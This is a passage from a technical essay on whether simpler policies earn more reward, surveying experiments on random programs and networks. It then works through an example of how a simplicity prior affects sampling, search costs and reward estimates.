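Older work on genetic programming, which searches for programs by a process like natural selection, provides a different kind of evidence. In the Santa Fe ant problem, a program guides an artificial ant along a broken trail of food. The ant can sense only whether food is directly ahead. The program is a policy, and its reward is the amount of food eaten.

Langdon and Poli (1998) sampled random programs for this task and measured complexity by program size. On average, the share of programs that were among the best changed only slowly with size.

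*How Santa Fe Ants Evolve* (2013) examines the average score of random programs instead. Programs that visit more cells find more food on average. Programs with a longer default routine behave more like a random walk, and their average score approaches that of a random walk. In 10,000 simulated random walks of 600 instructions each, the ant visited 123 cells and scored 12.3 on average.

Langdon (1999), in *Scaling of program fitness spaces*, studied how the behaviour of random programs changes as they grow. In slides on this work, he states that above a threshold size, the proportion of programs that compute each function no longer depends on length. He has a proof for programs that are simple lists of instructions and experimental evidence for programs with a tree structure. Since reward depends only on what a program does, the distribution of reward must also stop depending on length above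 that threshold.

This result is about program size, which can differ greatly from description length. According to *The distribution of amorphous computer outputs*, almost all long programs on an average computing device produce a constant. A million-instruction program that always outputs 0 has a tiny K. A random sample of large programs may therefore contain very few policies with a high K.

#### Networks with random weights

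Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested untrained neural networks on five small control tasks that were then standard benchmarks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each task they generated 10,000 networks with random weights at each of three sizes, and ran each network for 20 episodes. The networks had no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers, which for the pole task meant 8, 24 or 40 weights.

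The great majority of networks of every size did badly, but the pole task was so easy that more than 3% of the smallest networks solved it. For each of the other tasks, the table shows the average score of the best network (higher is better).

| Task | No hidden layer | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −812 | −870 | −635 |
| Mountain Car | −120 | −138 | −123 |
| Mountain Car, continuous control | 0 | 44 | 96 |
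| Acrobot | −76 | −77 | −76 |

The best score clearly rises with network size only in the continuous Mountain Car task. In Pendulum, the best network is among the largest, but the score needed to be in the top 0.1% falls slightly with size, from −917 to −940, so the higher maximum comes from very few networks.

Adding bias inputs, which give each unit an adjustable starting value, increased the number of weights but usually lowered the scores. In the continuous Mountain Car task, they increased the largest networks from 28 weights to 37, and the score needed for the top 0.1% fell from 73.5 to 0. A network with bias inputs can match any network without them by setting the extra weights to zero, so adding them cannot lower the true best-reward curve. The scores fell only because good policies became rarer among the random samples.

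*Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) uses mutual information to measure how much information a policy's weights carry about its reward. Mutual information is zero exactly when two quantities are independent, so it also detects relations that a correlation misses, such as rewards that vary more as description length grows.

Furuta and colleagues measured the mutual information between a policy's weights and its reward. They did not measure description length, but a policy's weights determine its length, so the length cannot carry more information about the reward than the weights do. If the mutual information is small for a task, the relation between length and reward must also be weak, at least for policies drawn in the same way.

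Their main aim was to predict which tasks are easy for learning algorithms. Across 12 control tasks, a variant of the measure that focuses on near-optimal episodes had a correlation of 0.81 with the average score of trained agents, compared with 0.37 for the variance of rewards and 0.14 for the average score of random policies. A relation between length and reward among random policies may therefore not hold for trained ones.

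### Simple actions and simple responses

Several researchers have built a preference for simplicity into the agent itself and then examined its reward. They define simplicity differently from K(π). Their agents were also optimized for reward, so the results describe good policies rather than typical ones.

Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of the action sequence that a plan produces. They look for the sequence a₀, …, a_T with the highest value of

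total reward − β · K(a₀, …, a_T)

where β sets the penalty for complexity. If β is positive but small enough, the result is the simplest of all the plans that earn the maximum reward.

Plans with the same reward can differ greatly in complexity. If a robot has to reach a point ten squares to the right and ten squares up, it can take any of 184,756 shortest routes, which all earn the same reward. The route "ten right, then ten up" has a very short description, while most of the others have no pattern and take about 17 bits to single out from a list of all the routes.

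Finding the simplest plan is difficult because the complexity of the next action depends on the whole sequence, so K cannot be split into a separate amount for each step. Stefansson and Johansson prove that dynamic programming, the usual method of working backwards from the last step, therefore cannot solve the problem directly. One of their algorithms uses dynamic programming to find all the optimal actions, then searches among them for a simple sequence.

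In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023), Saanum, Éltető and colleagues trained agents that received a bonus for compressible action sequences. One version compressed the actions with LZ4, a standard compression program, and penalized the agent for the bits that each new action added. In eight simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming, this version usually learned faster than existing methods and often finished with a higher reward. At worst, it matched the learning curve of the algorithm it was based on.

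The advantage came from compressibility and not just from less random behaviour. It disappeared when Saanum and colleagues rounded the actions so coarsely that every sequence looked simple, or so finely that none did. But many of their tasks reward repeated movements, and they do not expect the same advantage in every kind of task. A second version, which used a neural network to measure how predictable the actions were, received only about three quarters as much reward as the LZ4 version in the hopping, running and walking tasks.

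#### How much actions depend on the situation

In cognitive science, the usual measure of policy complexity is the mutual information between states and actions, I(A; S). It is low if an agent acts much the same way in every situation. This measure can differ from description length. The policies "copy" and "opposite" each carry 1 bit of information about the coin, although their programs have different lengths. A policy that follows a random table of two actions for 1,024 states takes about 1,024 bits to describe, but its mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit because there are only two actions.

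Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated agents to maximise reward minus β · I(A; S). The agents had to cross a frozen lake with holes or walk along a cliff, both on small grids. Wu and Sims averaged the results of 50 training runs for each penalty β. Agents with a lower penalty used more complex policies and earned more reward.

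This relation shows the highest reward possible at each level of complexity, but it measures complexity by mutual information rather than description length. Every policy within a small complexity budget is also within a larger one, so the highest possible reward cannot fall as the budget grows. A complex policy can still perform badly. In the coin-copying task, the "opposite" policy has the same mutual information as "copy" but earns no reward.

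The advantage of complexity also depends on how stable the task is. When Wu and Sims changed the layout every 100 episodes, agents with a strong penalty lost less reward immediately after each change, but agents with a weak penalty earned more by the end of each period.

The model is meant to apply to people, and Saanum and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that people also rely on compressed policies. Wu and Sims connect the model with William Hick's experiments, in which people took longer to respond when the choice required more information. Their own agents show the same pattern because the model calculates reaction time from policy complexity, so the simulations illustrate the theory but do not provide new evidence about human behaviour.

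### Trained networks

In recent work on large neural networks, researchers have studied whether simple networks perform better and how common good policies are near a trained network.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates a network's predictions by polynomials along paths between data points. A network counts as simple if low-degree polynomials are enough. This measure predicted how well networks handled new data across a range of tasks and network designs. Penalizing complexity during training improved results in image classification, text classification and reinforcement learning.

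*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) addresses description length more directly by connecting K with the smallest overall size of weights that a network needs. It concludes that the common practice of penalising large weights already acts as a strong simplicity prior. Engineers who use this penalty may therefore be unintentionally favouring policies with short descriptions.

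Both results concern networks already trained to fit data. Among these, simpler networks may generalise better because they are less likely to have fitted chance patterns in the data. Most simple networks, including one that gives the same answer to every input, have not been fitted to any data and perform badly.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, sampled policies around trained language models. They added a small random number to every weight and counted how often this improved the model's score on a task. Their measure, solution density, is

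δ(m) = Pr[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

where θ stands for the trained weights, ε for the random changes, s for the score and m for the required improvement. In a family of models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, the density rose steadily with the size of the model. Small models had almost no better versions nearby, while large ones had many.

Gan and Isola tested 500 random changes on seven tasks and found that the changes that helped most with one task tended to harm performance on others. Part of the improvement came from better formatting of the answers rather than better reasoning.

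Luck also explains some of the apparent successes. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the search on school mathematics problems with 18 models. For each model, it tries 300 randomly changed versions, keeps the 20 that score highest, and tests those on new problems. The search found real improvements in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only 20% of the selected versions still beat the original on the new problems.

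Neither study measures description length, but Gan and Isola's method of generating variants shows how much it depends on the starting point. A random number generator produces all the changes to the model from a single seed. Someone who already has the trained model can therefore identify one of 5,000 variants with about 12 bits, plus a few more for the size of the changes. Without the model, the same variant could take billions of bits to describe. Training has in effect produced a reference machine on which some good policies have very short descriptions.

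The kind of training also matters. In a smaller experiment on continuing simple curves, Gan and Isola made small random changes to networks' weights to look for versions that could continue a straight line. The changes had almost no effect on the predictions of an untrained network. In a network trained on many kinds of curve, they produced varied continuations, some of them good. A network trained only on straight lines was already almost perfect, so random changes could not improve it.

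## How the relation affects sampling

Hernández-Orallo proves two results for a population in which a policy's weight is independent of its reward and half the policies earn more than the average. The first policy drawn has an even chance of earning at least the average. If only one policy earns the maximum, the tester has to draw half the population for an even chance of finding it.

Under a simplicity prior, the second result can hold only as an average. Suppose the rewards are assigned to the policies at random, and a tester then draws half the policies without replacement. The weights affect which policies are in the sample, but not how many. The best policy is equally likely to be any member of the population, so the sample contains it with probability exactly one half for any weights, including 2^(−K).

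### A population of 2,046 programs

Take all binary programs with 1 to 10 bits, treat each as a distinct policy, and let program length stand in for K. There are 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 of them. There are 2^l programs of length l, each with a weight proportional to 2^(−l), so every length gets a tenth of the total weight. A single program of length l has the weight

w = 2^(−l) / 10

With random rewards, the chance that the first draw is above average is typically within about five percentage points of 50%, so the first result nearly holds for individual assignments. The number of draws needed to find the best policy varies far more. The table gives the number needed for a 50% chance of finding it.

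| Length of best policy | Policies of that length | Draws with replacement | Draws without replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 8 | 56 | about 46 |
| 7 bits | 128 | 887 | about 410 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 1,775 | about 660 |
| 9 bits | 512 | 3,549 | about 990 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 7,098 | about 1,390 |
| Any, with equal weights | 2,046 | 1,418 | 1,023 |

When policies are sampled with replacement, the simplicity prior does better than equal weights if the best policy has 7 bits or fewer, and worse if it has 8 or more, as 88% of policies do. Without replacement, it does worse only if the best policy has 10 bits, but half of all policies have that length.

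The difference between the last two columns comes from repeated draws. The two one-bit policies together make up a tenth of all draws, so each turns up about 70 times in 1,418 draws with replacement. If the task is deterministic, repeats add little work for a tester who records past results, because no policy needs to be run twice. If rewards are noisy, a repeat at least gives another measurement.

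### Why the prior cannot help under independence

With replacement, a policy of weight w first appears after 1/w draws on average. If the best policy is equally likely to be any of n policies, the expected number of draws is therefore the average of 1/w over the population. This average is never less than n. For every policy,

(1 − nw)² / w ≥ 0, and so 1/w ≥ 2n − n²w.

The weights sum to 1, so their average is 1/n. Averaging both sides over the population gives

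average of 1/w ≥ 2n − n = n

with equality only if all the weights are equal. In the example the average is 6,833, so the simplicity prior needs about 3.3 times as many draws as equal weights.

The prior can therefore reduce the number of draws only if good policies tend to be short. Even a tester who is sure of this should not draw each policy in proportion to its chance of being the best. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, shows this for airport-style security checks. Choosing people for a second screening in proportion to their prior probability of guilt is no more efficient than choosing at random, because officers keep screening the same innocent people.

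The calculation for policies is short. If policy i is the best with probability p_i, the expected number of draws is

Σ p_i / w_i

With w_i = p_i, every term is 1, so the sum is n, the same as for equal weights. The best choice is to make w_i proportional to the square root of p_i, which Press calls square-root biased sampling. For a simplicity prior, a policy's weight then halves with every two extra bits instead of every one.

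The next table compares the average number of draws under two assumptions. In the middle column, a policy's length is unrelated to its chance of being the best. In the last column, each policy's chance of being the best equals its weight under the simplicity prior.

| Method | Best policy equally likely to be any | Best policy follows the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, with replacement | 2,046 | 2,046 |
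| Simplicity prior, with replacement | 6,833 | 2,046 |
| Square root of the prior, with replacement | 2,622 | 1,120 |
| Equal weights, without replacement | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Simplicity prior, without replacement | 1,024 | 412 |
| Shortest first, without replacement | 1,024 | 305 |

With replacement, the simplicity prior does no better than equal weights in either column. Without replacement, it saves more than half the draws if short policies are favoured and adds no draws on average if length is irrelevant. The prior is risky if the task favours long policies. When the best policy has 10 bits, drawing from the prior without replacement takes 1,293 draws on average.

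Weights matter less when good policies are common. If 5% of the policies at every length are good enough, each draw has a 5% chance of success under either set of weights, and 14 draws give about an even chance of finding at least one good enough policy.

### Estimating the best and the average reward

The highest reward in a sample is lower than the highest in the population whenever the sample misses the best policies. In the example, 1,000 draws with replacement from the simplicity prior contain only about 450 different policies. If the best policy is equally likely to be any of the 2,046, the sample has a 22% chance of including it. With equal weights, the sample would contain about 790 different policies and have a 39% chance of including the best one.

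The sample also distorts the best-reward curve. It contains nearly all the policies of up to 5 bits but only about 95 of the 1,024 10-bit policies. If each policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, whatever its length, the chance that at least one 10-bit policy succeeds is 64% in the whole population but only 9% in the sample. A tester could easily conclude that longer policies bring no improvement.

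Hernández-Orallo points out that small samples also make a task look easier than it is. His threshold depends on the highest reward found, so if the sample misses the best policy, the threshold drops to a level that the sampled policies can reach. This is why one of his cellular automata appeared much harder once he tested more policies.

Noise pushes the estimate in the other direction. Levin search tries up to about 2^i programs in phase i, and Hernández-Orallo warns that some bad ones will pass by chance. If each bad policy in the example had a 5% chance of passing, about 100 of them would. Rejecting a good policy does less harm than accepting a bad one, because the search tries the rejected policy again in the next phase but ends once it accepts one. So when a policy passes, he tests it in extra trials, for instance 30, before ending the search.

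#### Two different averages

The average reward under the prior and the plain average over all policies answer different questions. The first is what a tester can expect from one draw, and the second describes the list of policies as a whole. They are related by

average under w = plain average + n · Cov(w, R)

where the covariance counts every policy equally. Suppose each policy in the example earns a tenth of its length, so that a 10-bit policy earns 1. The average under the simplicity prior is 0.55 and the plain average is 0.90.

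A tester who has drawn from the prior can still estimate the plain average by multiplying each reward by 1/(nw) before averaging. In the example, this factor is about 5 for a 10-bit policy and 0.01 for a one-bit policy. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise, because a few heavily weighted policies largely determine the result. The effective sample size is roughly the number of draws with equal weights that would give the same precision:

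N_eff = N · n / (average of 1/w)

Here 1,000 draws from the prior are worth about 300. By the inequality proved above, N_eff can never exceed N.

Reweighting in the other direction reduces the effective sample size even more. If a tester draws 1,000 policies with equal weights and wants the average under the simplicity prior, the effective sample size is only about 49. The two one-bit policies carry a tenth of the prior's weight, but only about one of the 1,000 draws will be a one-bit policy.

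Reweighting cannot correct the sample maximum, because a policy that the tester never drew has no reward to reweight.

### Sampling each length separately

To find out how length and reward are related, a tester needs enough policies of every length. A thousand draws that weight every policy equally would include about 500 policies of 10 bits, 16 of 5 bits and one of 1 bit. Drawing 100 at each length lets the tester compare the average and spread of reward across lengths with similar precision.

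In the example, the simplicity prior also gives about 100 draws per length, but this depends on how programs are encoded. In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo compares several codes for tasks, and the same arithmetic applies to policies. In a unary code, which has one program of each length, each extra bit halves the total weight of the programs at a given length. If programs consist of 4-bit symbols and one symbol marks the end, each extra symbol reduces that total by only a sixteenth. Two testers who both use 2^(−length) can therefore draw very different numbers of long programs.

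Sampling each length separately is a form of stratified sampling. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, use it to estimate Legg and Hutter's intelligence score. They generate environments as random programs and group them by properties such as length and the presence of certain patterns of symbols. The estimate is

Σ P_k · (average result in group k)

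where P_k is the total probability of group k. The best allocation gives each group a number of draws proportional to P_k times the standard deviation of its results. Legg and Veness don't know these deviations in advance, so they estimate them as they go and move draws to the groups where they help most. This made their test about four times as efficient.

The same formula works for policies grouped by length. It gives the average under the simplicity prior with P_k = 1/10 and the plain average with P_k = 2^k/2,046, so we can estimate both from one set of runs. If rewards vary five times as much at 10 bits as at 2 bits, estimating the average under the prior calls for five times as many draws at 10 bits as at 2 bits.

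The group probabilities are essential. If a tester draws 100 programs of each length and weights them only by 2^(−length), the one-bit programs get half the total weight and the 10-bit programs get 0.1%, when each group should get a tenth.

When estimating difficulty, Hernández-Orallo applied the simplicity prior to a sample with equal numbers of programs of each size, without allowing for the much larger number of long programs in the full language. This is consistent if the sample is the whole population of interest, but it gives long programs less influence on the estimates than they would have in the full language.

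He also measures length in compressed instructions rather than bits. He dismisses the conversion factor as irrelevant because it is the same for every policy, which is correct for rank correlations but not for weights. If he put these lengths straight into 2^(−K), as his description suggests, each extra instruction halved a policy's weight. With lengths in bits, each extra instruction would have divided the weight by six.

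### Programs and behaviours

In practice, many programs produce the same policy, although the example so far has counted each program as a different one. When Hernández-Orallo removed repeated policies, his sample of 1,900 shrank to 1,349 and his sample of 9,500 to 5,922. He kept the repeats in his analysis to preserve the original distribution.

Suppose the 255 programs in the example that begin with 000 always answer 0 and ignore their remaining bits. If all the other programs behave differently from these and from one another, the population has 1,792 behaviours. The weight of "always answer 0" then depends on whether the tester counts programs or behaviours.

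| What the tester counts | Weight of "always answer 0" |
|---|---|
| Every program, simplicity prior | 10% |
| Only the shortest program for each behaviour, simplicity prior | 1.4% |
| Every program, equally | 12.5% |
| Every behaviour, equally | 0.06% |

If this behaviour were the best, a tester sampling from the simplicity prior would need 7 draws for a 50% chance of finding it when the prior counts every program that produces it, but 51 draws when the prior counts only the shortest.

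The definition w(π) ∝ 2^(−K(π)) counts only the shortest program. Legg and Veness count every program that defines an environment, so that they can generate random programs and run them without calculating K. Everitt and colleagues note that for a universal machine the two approaches agree up to a constant factor. They consider this factor irrelevant, but it can matter in a small test, as it does here.

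Counting every program makes sense if the tester wants to know what random programming would produce. Counting each behaviour once is better for measuring the number of different ways to succeed. It is also the right way to apply the results about random rewards, because programs that behave identically in a task must earn the same reward.

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. A tester can compare their actions in a deterministic task of fixed length, but programs that match in one task may differ in another.

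### Searching with feedback

All the methods above fix the weights or the order before the tester sees any reward. An adaptive search instead chooses each next policy based on the rewards so far, for example by modifying a policy that did well.

Favoring simple policies when sampling brings no benefit under the assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) describes these assumptions as very strong. Even when description length is uninformative, rewards can still be informative. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the aim is to find the maximum quickly, all searches with a fixed order can perform equally well while adaptive searches differ in performance.

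Suppose, for example, that one of the 1,024 10-bit programs is a hidden target, that each is equally likely to be it, and that each program's reward is the share of its bits that match the target. Searching in any fixed order takes 512.5 runs on average to find the target. An adaptive searcher can start with any program and flip one bit at a time, keeping each change that raises the reward, and find the target in at most 11 runs. Length doesn't affect either result because all the programs have 10 bits.

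Hernández-Orallo leaves adaptive search out of his measure partly because such a search depends on the policy language, as the example also illustrates. Randomly reassigning the 1,024 programs to the same policies leaves every length and simplicity weight unchanged, along with the difficulty for a blind search. But flipping a bit now leads to an unrelated policy, so the adaptive searcher loses its advantage.

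Difficulty would also have many possible definitions. Hernández-Orallo mentions the length of the shortest path to a good policy along which reward never falls, and the best policy found by a breadth-first search, which tries all the nearest variants before moving further away. The search might or might not allow backtracking. Some agents also try out policies in a mental model of the environment and reject the bad ones without running them.

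He adds that a rating which doesn't assume a particular search method can be used for many kinds of agent, so calculating it is more worthwhile.

These reasons justify using blind search as a common scale, but not treating its results as the effort a learning agent will need. In the hidden-target task, blind search with equal weights has a difficulty of 9, since 512 draws give an even chance. On the same logarithmic scale, 11 runs come to about 3.5.

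### Choosing the weights

The best way to draw policies depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Suitable way of drawing policies |
|---|---|
| How hard is the task for a blind search that favours short programs? | Simplicity prior without replacement, or shortest first |
| Which policy in a finite list is best, if length is no guide? | Any order that avoids repeats |
| How does reward vary with length? | A fixed number of policies at each length |
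| What does the average policy in the list earn? | Equal weights, or separate samples for each length, combined by the number of policies |
| How rare is an agent's success among simple policies? | Simplicity prior, or separate samples for each length, combined by their weight under the prior |
| How will a system do against the agents it is likely to meet? | The frequencies of those agents, which usually reflect past success |
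| How hard is the task for a particular learning method? | Repeated runs of that method |

The simplicity prior is part of what the tester measures when asking about rarity, so replacing it with equal weights would change the question. When the tester is looking for the best policy in a list, the weights only guide the search, so the tester can use whichever weights find that policy fastest.

A tester who isn't sure which question will matter can record each policy's length, its reward and the probability of drawing it. Other researchers can then recalculate averages for different weights without running the policies again, as long as every policy they care about could have been sampled.
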